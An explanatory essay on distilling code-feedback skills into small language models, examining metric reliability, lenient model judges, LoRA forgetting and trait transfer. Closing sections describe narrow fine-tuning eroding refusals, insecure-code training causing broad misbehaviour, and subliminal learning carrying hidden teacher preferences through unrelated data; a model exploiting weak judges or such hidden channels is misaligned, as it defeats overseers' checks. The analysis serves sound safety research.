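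The ratings also depend heavily on one person. Kumar checked DeepSeek-R1's feedback before training and was then the main rater of the student model's comments. A second researcher cross-checked the labels, and the two refined the criteria through discussion, but they don't report how often they agreed. A rater's preferences alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 61%, but they could explain a 7-point difference.

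### What seven undergraduates thought

Kumar and Maarek also asked seven undergraduates to compare the fine-tuned model's feedback with ordinary compiler error messages and with feedback from ChatGPT, which was not used in the training. The participants saw four faulty programs and rated each kind of feedback from 1 to 5 for usefulness, clarity and structure.

The participants agreed that the compiler messages did not help, and they gave the fine-tuned model and ChatGPT similar ratings. Several found ChatGPT too wordy, and some worried that its corrected code would tempt people to copy the answer without reading the explanation. One participant said the fine-tuned model's feedback was precise and encouraged people to think. Another wanted more explanation of technical phrases such as "incompatible types".

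These ratings are weak evidence that the small model is as accurate as ChatGPT. Beginners can judge whether a comment is clear, but they can't always tell what is wrong with a program, which is why they need feedback. If 47% of the model's comments are misleading, the chance that none of four randomly chosen comments is misleading is about 8%. So the participants probably saw some misleading advice and still rated the feedback well, unless the four comments were better than the model's usual output. Similarly, if an organisation asked ordinary users whether an AI system's safety warnings were helpful, their answers would mostly reflect how the warnings read.

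### A larger experiment with a proprietary teacher

*Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025), from the University of New South Wales, provides stronger evidence that small models can learn this kind of task. It used C programs written by real beginners. The university's compiler has a help function that explains errors, and its logs held about 230,000 requests. The researchers took 40,000 of these, more than 100 times as many examples as each Code Llama model had for training, and had OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1 write the explanations.

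They then used QLoRA to train three open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights. Every model, tuned or not, received the same detailed prompt, which asked for a plain-language version of the error, its likely causes and a hint. So the untuned models had better instructions than Code Llama had in its baseline condition, but they had no worked examples.

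Four experienced teaching staff rated explanations of 100 errors from later terms without knowing which model had written each one. Their criteria included whether an explanation was technically correct and whether it was free of wrong or irrelevant information ("selectivity").

| | Correct, before tuning | Correct, after | Selective, before tuning | Selective, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
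| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 (teacher) | 0.92 | – | 0.90 | – |

With 100 explanations per model, the standard error of each gain in correctness is under 6 percentage points, so the gains of 15 points for Qwen3-4B and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B are well outside sampling error. Qwen3-32B did not gain in correctness and had little room to, because it already matched its teacher before training. An organisation that wants to distil a skill should check that the teacher is better at it than the student, especially when the student is a strong recent model.

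The tuned Llama's correctness of 0.88 can't be compared directly with Code Llama's 61% because the tasks differ too much. Besides the program, the models in the C experiment received the compiler's error message and, where available, the values of the program's variables. That information often points directly to the fault. The models were also newer, and the criteria were different. A safety evaluator usually has no equivalent of a compiler message showing where to look, so its situation is closer to Code Llama's.

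Despite high correctness, the feedback usually failed at least one of the eight criteria, which included clarity and not giving away the solution. The tuned Llama met all eight for 26% of compile-time errors and 28% of run-time errors, compared with 34% and 30% for GPT-4.1.

### When language models do the rating

Lee Solano and colleagues wanted to evaluate explanations of 8,000 errors, too many for four people, so they also used three language models as judges. An explanation counted as meeting a criterion only if all three judged that it did. By their ratings, fine-tuning raised Llama's correctness from 0.48 to 0.84, a gain of 36 points, compared with 21 in the experts' ratings. For Qwen3-32B, the judges' ratings of completeness (whether an explanation contained everything needed to understand the error) fell from 0.63 to 0.38 after fine-tuning, while the experts' ratings barely changed,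 from 0.78 to 0.79.

Agreement between the judges and the experts, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.75 for correctness to 0.05 for completeness. The experts agreed with one another fairly well on completeness (0.56), so the low figure suggests a fault in the automatic judging. The experts differed so much on whether an explanation asked a useful guiding question (−0.12) that no judge could have matched them on that criterion.

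Even the 0.75 for correctness is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge can get a high AC1 by always giving the more common answer. Averaged over all the models, the experts rated about 85% of the explanations correct, so a judge that called every explanation correct would find no errors but still have an AC1 of about 0.83, higher than that of the three language models.

GPT-4.1 was both the teacher and one of the judges. Lee Solano and colleagues note that it may have favoured explanations that resembled its own, and that adding other judges and requiring a unanimous verdict do not seem to have removed the bias.

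A smaller experiment suggests how much such judges can overstate a model's accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas trained Llama-3.2-1B on feedback that the proprietary GPT-4o-mini had written about Python programs. According to a panel of three model judges, the share of accurate explanations rose from 20.7% to 60.6%. These figures are almost the same as Code Llama's by coincidence, so they don't count as a replication.

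One of the researchers then rated 40 pieces of feedback by hand, from several versions of two small models, and found only 8 of the explanations accurate. The judges had accepted 13, of which the researcher rated 6, nearly half, as wrong. The sample was a hard test because it came from five programs that had passed many of their tests and so probably contained subtle bugs. Koutcheme and colleagues advise using the judges' figures to rank models, not to measure absolute quality. Read that way, their result supports the claim that fine-tuning helps a small model, but not that 60% of its explanations are right.

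### How to read a BERTScore of 0.84

Kumar and Maarek scored all the comments against DeepSeek-R1's feedback. BLEU and ROUGE-L were low in every condition and BERTScore was high, which they took as a sign that the models had written meaningful feedback close to the reference. But the untuned model had a BERTScore of 0.84 and an accuracy of 20 to 26%, so they concluded that a high BERTScore does not guarantee good teaching and cautioned against relying on automatic scores alone.

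That caution is right, but 0.84 may not be a high score, which would make the contrast less surprising. If it came from the default English encoder, the conversion in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* turns it into about 0.05, barely above the level of unrelated sentences. The rescaled value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08, since the published figure has only two decimals. If so, the untuned model's BERTScore is almost the lowest one can expect for English text, which agrees reasonably well with the human rating of 20 to 26%.

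In *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore*, dzf0023 (2023), a user of the BERTScore software, reported the same difficulty with a much odder pair of texts. Comparing "aaaaaa" with "hello there" gave a score of about 0.8. A developer replied that this was reasonable for the default encoder, and showed that rescaling turned the 0.81 into −0.13. The user had got 0.24 for the same pair on another computer, but the developer could not reproduce that result.

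This reading depends on an assumption about the encoder, which Kumar and Maarek do not name. The software of Zhang and colleagues supports about 130 encoders, each with its own baseline score for unrelated sentences. If the baseline here was well below 0.83, an untuned score of 0.84 would show real similarity to the references, and the contrast with 20% accuracy would be as striking as it first appears. Publishing the settings that the software prints with each score, as its developers ask researchers to do, would have settled the question.

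Unrelated sentences from the web are also a very low standard for this task. Two comments about different bugs in Java programs will still share words such as "method", "variable" and "compile", so they should score higher than two random sentences. A better zero point would be the average score of each comment against the feedback for some other program. If the untuned model scored 0.84 against the right references and 0.83 against the wrong ones, almost all of its score would come from simply writing about Java.

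The 0.84 is hard to interpret, but the scores ranked the three conditions in the same order as the human rater did. The fine-tuned model came first on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, followed by the model given three examples and then the baseline. Someone who only needed to choose among the three would have picked the same model from the scores as from Kumar's ratings.

A score unrelated to quality would put the three conditions in this order one time in six. A score that measured only how closely a comment matched DeepSeek-R1's phrasing would also produce this order, whether or not the comments were true. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references, and the fine-tuned model had trained on 340 examples of its writing, while the model with a longer prompt had seen three and the baseline none.

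We cannot separate these explanations using averages for the three conditions, because the condition with the most exposure to the teacher's style also had the most accurate comments. We would have to check whether the comments Kumar rated correct scored higher than those she rated wrong within a single condition, where the model's training and prompt are the same for every comment.

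## Do the scores agree with human judgement of comments on code?

Automatic scores agree only weakly with people about the quality of individual comments on code. We can't tell this from Kumar and Maarek's averages, but other researchers have compared scores and human ratings comment by comment, mostly for code review and for short summaries of what code does. BLEU and ROUGE are more useful for comparing whole systems, but only when the systems' scores differ by a fair amount.

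### Grading 5,164 review comments by hand

In code review, programmers check a colleague's change before it becomes part of a shared project, and write comments on what to improve. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of such comments called GradedReviews. The researchers took 1,291 Java methods from open-source projects, each with one comment by a human reviewer, and collected the comments that four automatic systems had written about the same methods. Three of the researchers graded all 5,164 generated comments against the human ones. A grade of 1 meant the comment was unrelated to the reviewer's, 4 meant it made the same point in other words, and 5 meant it was identical.

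| Human reviewer | Automatic system | BLEU (0–100) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We don't need super here" | "Unnecessary call to super" | 17.5 | 4 |
| "why waste time whitelisting it?" | "why do you want to whitelist it at the end?" | 12.9 | 4 |
| "swallow?" | "stringbuilder?" | 70.7 | 1 |

Programmers say that code "swallows" an error when it catches and silently ignores it. A StringBuilder is an unrelated tool for assembling text. The two comments share only the question mark, which BLEU counts as a word. One common form of smoothing gives them a BLEU score of 70.7. Half of the single words match, and smoothing changes the fraction of matching word pairs from 0/1 to 1/2. A two-word text has no sequences of three or four words, so smoothing changes those fractions from 0/0 to 1.

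Jiang and colleagues measured agreement across the whole benchmark with Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items.

| Score | Spearman correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.21 |
| BLEU | 0.22 |
| ROUGE | 0.25 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT-4o as judge | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder as judge | 0.49 |

Embedding similarity turns each whole comment into one vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors, whereas BERTScore compares comments word by word. The 0.38 is for the best of five embedding models. The worst, CodeBERT, reached only 0.12, so using vectors does not by itself make a score reliable.

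These correlations look worse than they are, because people gave 91% of the comments a 1. BLEU gives nearly every comment a different score, so it ranks those 4,690 comments even though their human grades are the same. If n comments fall into groups of t comments with the same grade, a score with almost no ties can reach a correlation of at most about √(1 − Σ(t/n)³). The largest group contributes 0.908³, or 0.75, to the sum, which makes the limit about 0.50. Embedding similarity is fairly close to that limit. The two judges gave whole grades from 1 to 5, so they could in principle have reached a correlation of 1.

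Another comparison suggests that the judges' lead over embeddings is smaller than it seems. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of two groups that score above the cut-off. Between comments graded 1 and comments graded 4, it was 0.44 for BLEU, 0.73 for both embedding similarity and ChatGPT, and 0.79 for DeepSeek-Coder. Comparing meanings works better than counting shared words, but no method separates the two groups completely. ChatGPT gave exactly the same grade as the researchers 80% of the time, which is less than the 91% that grading every comment 1 would have achieved.

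### One change can deserve several different comments

The graders never looked at the code. They treated the human reviewer's comment as the correct answer, as BLEU scoring does, so a grade of 1 means only that a system's comment did not make the reviewer's point.

Suppose a method leaves a file open, has a misleading name and crashes on empty input, but the reviewer mentions only the open file. A system that points out the crash has found a real fault, but it gets low BLEU and ROUGE scores and a grade of 1. If reviewers and systems each picked one of the three faults at random, a system that was always right would match the reference one time in three. Changes with more than one defect are common. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,269 code review tasks with an average of 2.37 known defects each.

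*Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveyed 24 studies and contrasted the BLEU scores of generated comments, which were between 1 and 12 out of 100, with the rates at which people accepted comments, which were 48 to 56%. The two ranges come from different systems, and the acceptance rates appear to come from two studies that offered three comments for each of 200 pieces of code. People found at least one of the three reasonable in 97 cases in the first study and 113 in the second. If each comment's chance of being reasonable was independent of the others, only about 20 to 24% of single comments were reasonable.

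A better comparison in the same survey comes from the developers of a system called AUGER, who took 100 of its comments that did not match the reference and found 51% of them useful, compared with 62% of comments by human reviewers. AUGER was also one of the four systems in GradedReviews, where at least 87% of its comments were unrelated to the reference. The two studies used different code and criteria, but together they suggest that many comments that look like failures when compared with the reference would help a programmer.

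The 62% also means that more than a third of the human comments were not useful. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) does not use human comments as references because they are often unclear or irrelevant, or suggest nothing to act on. Instead, it rates each generated comment directly for relevance, accuracy and whether the comment asks for a change that would improve the code.

### A similar summary may still be inaccurate

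For *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) had thirty professional programmers read 210 Java methods, each with a one-sentence summary from an existing project and another from a language model. The programmers rated one of the two summaries for accuracy, completeness and conciseness, then rated how similar the two were.

| Score | Correlation with rated similarity | Correlation with rated accuracy |
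|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The programmers' own similarity ratings | – | 0.55 |

SentenceBERT, an embedding method that represents a whole sentence as one vector, performed best, and Haque and colleagues recommend it for single summaries. BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-L. Even the programmers' own judgements of similarity, in the last row, predicted accuracy only moderately well, and this matters more than the differences between the metrics. SentenceBERT was already close to that level, so a better measure of similarity would have added little.

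The references were part of the problem, because programmers rated them less accurate than the generated summaries. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the summary is accurate) to 4 (strongly disagree), the references averaged 3.05 and the generated summaries 2.64. For a method named buildSpatialQueryString, the model wrote "build a query from the given string", which scored 1.5. The reference, which also included the detail that the query used a particular plugin's syntax, scored 2.5. The programmers may have marked down details that they could not check from the method alone. If so, a metric would give a cautious summary a lower score for omitting details that readers did not trust.

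### Ranking systems

Scores that are noisy for single comments can still rank systems sensibly when averaged, as they do in translation. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) tested how far apart two averages have to be to reflect a difference in human ratings. They had 226 people rate summaries of Java methods by five models. Five models make only ten pairs, so the researchers made artificial ones by replacing part of a model's output with summaries that people had rated higher or lower. They checked whether pairs with different metric scores also had different human ratings.

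Differences of less than 2 points out of 100 were unreliable for every metric. Between 2 and 5 points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but BLEU did not, even when calculated over a whole test set. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) applied the method to model-written programs. A difference of 2 points was enough on one dataset, but on another, which consisted of single lines of Python, the difference had to be at least 5 points.

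Researchers still report gains smaller than 2 points. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) reports a BLEU of 8.5 for its system, compared with 7.6 for an earlier one, LLaMA-Reviewer. The 2-point threshold comes from summaries and may not be exactly right for review comments, but a difference of 0.9 is weak evidence that a programmer would prefer the newer system's comments.

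Later findings on text about code are mixed. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, covers some studies in which BLEU and METEOR scores rose with human ratings and others in which the agreement was weak.

### Counting the bugs found

Developers review code largely to catch defects, so one alternative to matching words is to count defects. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used code changes that had introduced faults and cost a short-video company money. They measured *key bug inclusion*, the share of these faults that a system's comments identify, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of its comments that are irrelevant or wrong. This false alarm rate is one minus precision, not the false positive rate.

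| System | Key bugs found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | 0% | 98% |
| LLaMA-Reviewer | 2% | 98% |
| New framework with Qwen2 (72B) | 42% | 91% |
| New framework with Llama 3.1 (70B) | 20% | 84% |
| The same, with a final filter | 2% | 37% |

Like the Code Llama student, LLaMA-Reviewer is a small open model fine-tuned with LoRA. Its BLEU of 5.7 on a widely used dataset was higher than that of the systems its developers compared it with, but when tested on 45 serious bugs, it appears to have found one. The test was hard for it because it reads short pieces of code and some of the bugs depend on code elsewhere. Still, its higher BLEU gave no indication that it would miss nearly all of them.

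In the new framework, several language models review a change and filter one another's comments. The last two rows show that the final filter removed many false alarms, but also nearly all the comments that identified real bugs. The two measures should be reported together, because the false alarm rate alone would have made this look like a great improvement.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) measures a comment's effect differently. A second model revises the code based on the comment, which succeeds if the result is identical to the revision that followed the human reviewer's advice. Two comments with no words in common can therefore both succeed, but a good comment fails if it leads to a different fix. For example, advice to declare a list of Cars would fail if the human reviewer had asked for a cast.

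### Language models as judges of feedback

Researchers increasingly use a language model to decide whether a comment identifies a bug. Zheng and colleagues first tested whether they could rely on one for this. Four senior developers read a tenth of the comments that several models had written on the 2,269 tasks and recorded which ones identified a known defect. The researchers compared the automatic scores with these records using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

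ROUGE-L agreed with human judgement at a kappa of 0.21, and BLEU at 0.27. Three recent models reached 0.55 to 0.60 when they rated a comment's general quality, and 0.67 to 0.73 when they were given a known defect and checked whether the comment identified it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BLEU, because a score that is nearly always low can have a poor kappa even if it ranks comments well. Only 0.63% of the defects concerned security or privacy, so a judge could miss all of those and still have a high kappa.

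*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.82 between people's scores for code summaries and those of a GPT-based judge that used no reference summaries. A judge can still be more lenient than people when the correlation is high.

In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) found such leniency in GPT-4. They used 150 pieces of feedback that GPT-3.5 had written for beginners in a Finnish programming course. An experienced teacher had already recorded whether each piece mentioned every fault and whether it invented any. GPT-4 then answered the same questions, given the exercise, a model solution and the learner's program.

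| | Teacher said yes | GPT-4 said yes | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions every fault | 82 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 0.48 |
| Invents no faults | 78 of 150 | 106 of 150 | 0.40 |

The published precision and recall imply that, on each question, GPT-4 approved about half of the feedback the teacher had faulted. A safety judge that approved unsafe outputs as often would have a false negative rate of about 50%. GPT-4 also rated 99% of its own feedback as meeting all the criteria. Koutcheme and colleagues advise against relying on such a judge to approve individual pieces of feedback before learners see them, but think it can help people compare models or prompts.

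GPT-4 is now an old model, and judges are not always lenient. Lee Solano and colleagues required unanimous approval from three judges, and these were stricter than the experts on some criteria. An organisation therefore has to measure a judge's errors on each question it plans to ask.

### The case for keeping reference-based metrics

Heumüller and Ortmeier know the weaknesses of BLEU but still recommend reporting it, so that results can be compared, until someone shows that another metric is better. The 24 studies in their survey used 48 combinations of task and metric, 22 of which appeared in only one paper, so readers often could not tell whether one system had improved on another. Comparability is a good reason to print a BLEU score beside other results, but it does not justify presenting BLEU, which counts shared words, as a measure of "semantics similarity", as the benchmark *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*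 (2025) does.

A stronger defence is that the metrics work but the reference texts they compare against are bad. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support. Commit messages are short notes in which programmers explain what they changed and why. On a subset of higher-quality examples, reference-based scores correlated better with developers' ratings of how well a message explained what had changed. But across the full dataset, no reference-based score had a correlation above 0.20 with ratings of how well a message explained why the change was made, while a language model's scores reached 0.78.

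GradedReviews is a cleaner test of this defence. Its human graders used the same references as BLEU and also took them as correct, so mistakes in the references cannot explain why the graders and BLEU disagreed. BLEU and ROUGE did badly at the narrower task of measuring whether two comments make the same point.

The defence fits the Code Llama experiment better than ordinary code review, because each reference in the experiment named a bug that DeepSeek-R1 had planted in the program. A correct comment had less room to be about something else, so automatic scores would probably agree better with human ratings there than in GradedReviews. Correct comments could still differ in wording and in the fix they proposed.

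References can also be useful without BLEU or ROUGE. The judges that agreed best with Zheng and colleagues' developers had a known defect to look for. Part of their advantage came from answering the same question as the developers, who were also looking for known defects. But the result suggests that when people already know what is wrong with a piece of code, they should tell the judge and ask whether the comment identifies the fault.

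## What does a fine-tuned model copy from its teacher?

A student model quickly picks up its teacher's writing style, even from data that teaches it few new facts. It can also pick up a skill, but usually only the one the training examples exercise. Either change makes its text more like the teacher's, so a rise in BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore does not show which change occurred.

### Sounding like ChatGPT

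In 2023, many developers believed that small open models could nearly match ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights. To imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks, they trained models on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of its conversations and answers, gathered from public sources. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

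However, broad imitation did not improve, and sometimes lowered, scores on benchmarks of academic knowledge, factual questions and programming. Measurements of style help explain why the crowd workers were so impressed.

| | Before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
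| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling. Imitation closed 77% of the gap to that ceiling in word overlap, and nine-tenths of the gain came with the first 20 million tokens. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, broad imitation lowered scores.

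| Score on Natural Questions | 7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
| After broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| After narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

Overlap with ChatGPT's answers can rise while accuracy falls, because most of the words in an answer can match even when the key fact is wrong. The researchers' data includes a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out. Suppose ChatGPT answers, "The first Harry Potter movie came out in 2001." A model that replies only "2001" is right, but its ROUGE-L is 0.20 because it supplies one of the nine words. A model that writes the same sentence with "2002" is wrong and gets 0.89.

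The fall from 17 to 10 on Natural Questions probably overstates how much the model forgot. The benchmark accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, and a model trained on conversations tends to reply in full sentences. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. But answer format is a less convincing explanation for why scores on multiple-choice questions didn't improve.

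### Narrow training and narrow gains

To test narrow imitation, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these closed 5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gap with ChatGPT, and 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap. Some of that gain must come from format, since the researchers gave ChatGPT real examples from the benchmark to copy. Even so, a small set of examples of the right task improved scores on this test more than a far larger collection of general conversations did.

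The Code Llama student's training data was even narrower. From this evidence, we should expect it to write better comments on Java bugs, which it did, but we have no particular reason to expect it to judge medical advice or threats better.

The best argument for wider transfer comes from Gudibande and colleagues' own view that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model to use what it already has. Practice with Java might then teach a general habit, such as checking a text for faults and naming them, which would help with any danger the student could already recognise. But a model that does not know what SQL injection is would not learn it from comments on loops and classes.

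The same view implies that if a student model can't identify why a program fails, training it on confident explanations risks teaching it to write confident explanations of faults it can't identify. Some of the tuned Code Llama's misleading advice may have arisen this way, although the untuned model gave misleading advice more often.

### Stronger students and visible reasoning

Later experiments are more favourable to imitation. In many of them, the teacher is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in the Code Llama study. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (5 to 17 of 30 problems) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and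 from 48.9% to 57.0% on a programming benchmark.

These scores count correct answers, so the student learned more than style. The student was also a much stronger model than those of 2023, and its training data had passed checks for correct answers. But the training data and the tests both consisted of mathematics and programming problems. The result shows that narrow imitation can work very well, but it provides little evidence about skills outside the training data.

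Training on a teacher's reasoning seems to help a student if the reasoning is complete. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites completed 41.5% of its tasks when it trained on the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when it trained on the actions alone. It completed only 26.8% when each passage of reasoning was cut to 250 characters, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning partway through. Code Llama trained on finished explanations and hints, which do not show how DeepSeek-R1 would search an unfamiliar program for a fault.

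Even full traces bring uneven gains. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with the same models before distillation. Average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. Accuracy on syllogisms rose from 83.9% to 96.4%, but accuracy on common-sense judgements about causes rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%, and three of the six students got worse at those judgements. Deciding whether an answer could hurt someone is probably more like judging causes than solving syllogisms.

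The students also wrote much more after distillation, but the length of their traces corresponded less closely to the time people took to solve the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the students before distillation and 0.34 afterwards. Human solving time is a debatable standard for a language model, but the result suggests that the students learned to write at length without learning when length was useful.

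### How a teacher's mistakes reach the student

Suppose a teacher, shown a program x, writes comment y with probability q(y). Over many examples, the average training loss is

−Σ q(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the student's probability for the same comment. This is lowest when p equals q, so a perfect student would make the teacher's mistakes exactly as often as the teacher does.

In use, though, a model often gives only its most likely answer. A student that has learned how often its teacher gives each answer will then always be right if the teacher names the right fault 70% of the time and otherwise picks among several wrong ones. It will always be wrong if the teacher names the same wrong fault 70% of the time. Scattered errors can therefore disappear in distillation, while regular ones can become more frequent. Pădurean and colleagues' student, which was correct more often than the undergraduates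 whose comments it learned from, may be an example of scattered errors disappearing. Lee Solano and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that the biases of GPT-4.1 limit what their students can learn. A teacher that regularly overlooks one kind of danger would thus train its student to overlook it too.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training data directly, using traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The student averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before training and 66.3% after training on correct traces. Training only on traces that ended in a wrong answer raised the average to 63.1%, about two-thirds of that gain. Training on correct traces with all their steps shuffled produced no gain, with an average of 56.1%.

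I doubt that wrong code feedback would be so harmless. A long trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, and the student can use the method on a new problem. A comment of a few sentences contains little besides its diagnosis and advice, so if these are wrong, the student has little left to learn from.

A student model can also copy its teacher's confidence. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often Qwen3-8B went back to reconsider a step. It did so in every trace before training and in 12.6% of traces afterwards, close to the 10.6% rate in the training texts written by its teacher, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was shown the right answer before it wrote, which may explain why it rarely reconsidered a step, although its instructions also asked for a concise account. DeepSeek-R1 was also told which bug it was explaining,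 so Code Llama may have learned to write as confidently as if it already knew the answer.

### What LoRA learns and forgets

Training updated only 0.08% of the Code Llama student's weights, so full fine-tuning might have taught it more. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, a close relative of Code Llama. After training on about 110,000 programming examples, the model solved 36% of a set of Python problems with LoRA at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64. It solved 50% with either LoRA at rank 256 or full fine-tuning.

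LoRA's rank matters less when there is little training data. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded what its weights could store. Code Llama was fine-tuned on about 340 examples. Even at 200 tokens each (my assumption), that is 68,000 tokens for 5.2 million trained weights, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to have limited it.

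Kumar and Maarek adapted only the attention matrices, which may have been a bigger handicap. Thinking Machines got clearly worse results from adapting only attention than from adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each word after attention has gathered information from the others. Feed-forward LoRA at rank 128 beat attention-only LoRA at rank 256 with about the same number of trained weights. LoRA may therefore be able to do better with this data than the 61% the Code Llama student reached.

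The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes evidence that LoRA makes localised changes, such as how a response opens, and otherwise stays close to the original model. Such changes alone would copy style and little else. LoRA can also teach a model to use its abilities better, since Li and colleagues' student models gained about as much in mathematics and programming from LoRA as from full fine-tuning.

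LoRA also has a reputation for preserving what a model already knows. After the programming training, Biderman and colleagues tested the models on common sense and school science. Models trained with full fine-tuning averaged 41%, and those trained with LoRA at rank 64 averaged 51%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other PEFT methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

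Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, dispute the comparison with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had used, for each method, the learning rate (the size of each training step) at which the model learned most. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and also evaluated models partway through training. They found that full fine-tuning could learn at least as much as LoRA and forget less when it used the same optimizer (the rule for updating weights) as the model's original training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly reports that some LoRA settings forget more than full fine-tuning. Anyone who wants a student to keep its existing ability to recognise danger can't rely on LoRA for this, and has to test the student before and after training.

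### Effects on the student's own safety

Training on a teacher's text can change both how safely a student model behaves and how well it judges safety, which are separate things. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, imitation made the models' outputs less toxic, because ChatGPT often declined questionable requests and the students learned to decline them too. As in other cases of successful imitation, the training data contained examples of the behaviour, in this case refusals.

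Comments on Java bugs contain no examples of refusals, so training on them does not reward the student for keeping its earlier refusals. Those refusals can weaken even though every training example is harmless. Biderman and colleagues' tests of forgetting would not detect this, because a model can lose its refusals and still answer school science questions.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which narrow training did more damage: models fine-tuned on insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A student trained to criticize faulty programs also has training data full of bad code, but it learns to write the criticism, provided that the training loss counts the comment and leaves out the program. Otherwise the student also learns to produce the bugs.

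### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire its teacher's preferences from data that never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that is not a number and train a student on what remains. The student then names owls more often than it did before training when asked for its favourite animal.

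Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and their theoretical explanation depends on that. A simplified version runs as follows. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the preference. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

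δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

Whatever the input is about, the step never points away from the teacher's change, and it usually points partly towards it. The argument doesn't hold if the two models started from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account. An instruction to love owls acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent "owl" by different vectors, so the numbers one model generates carry little information for another.

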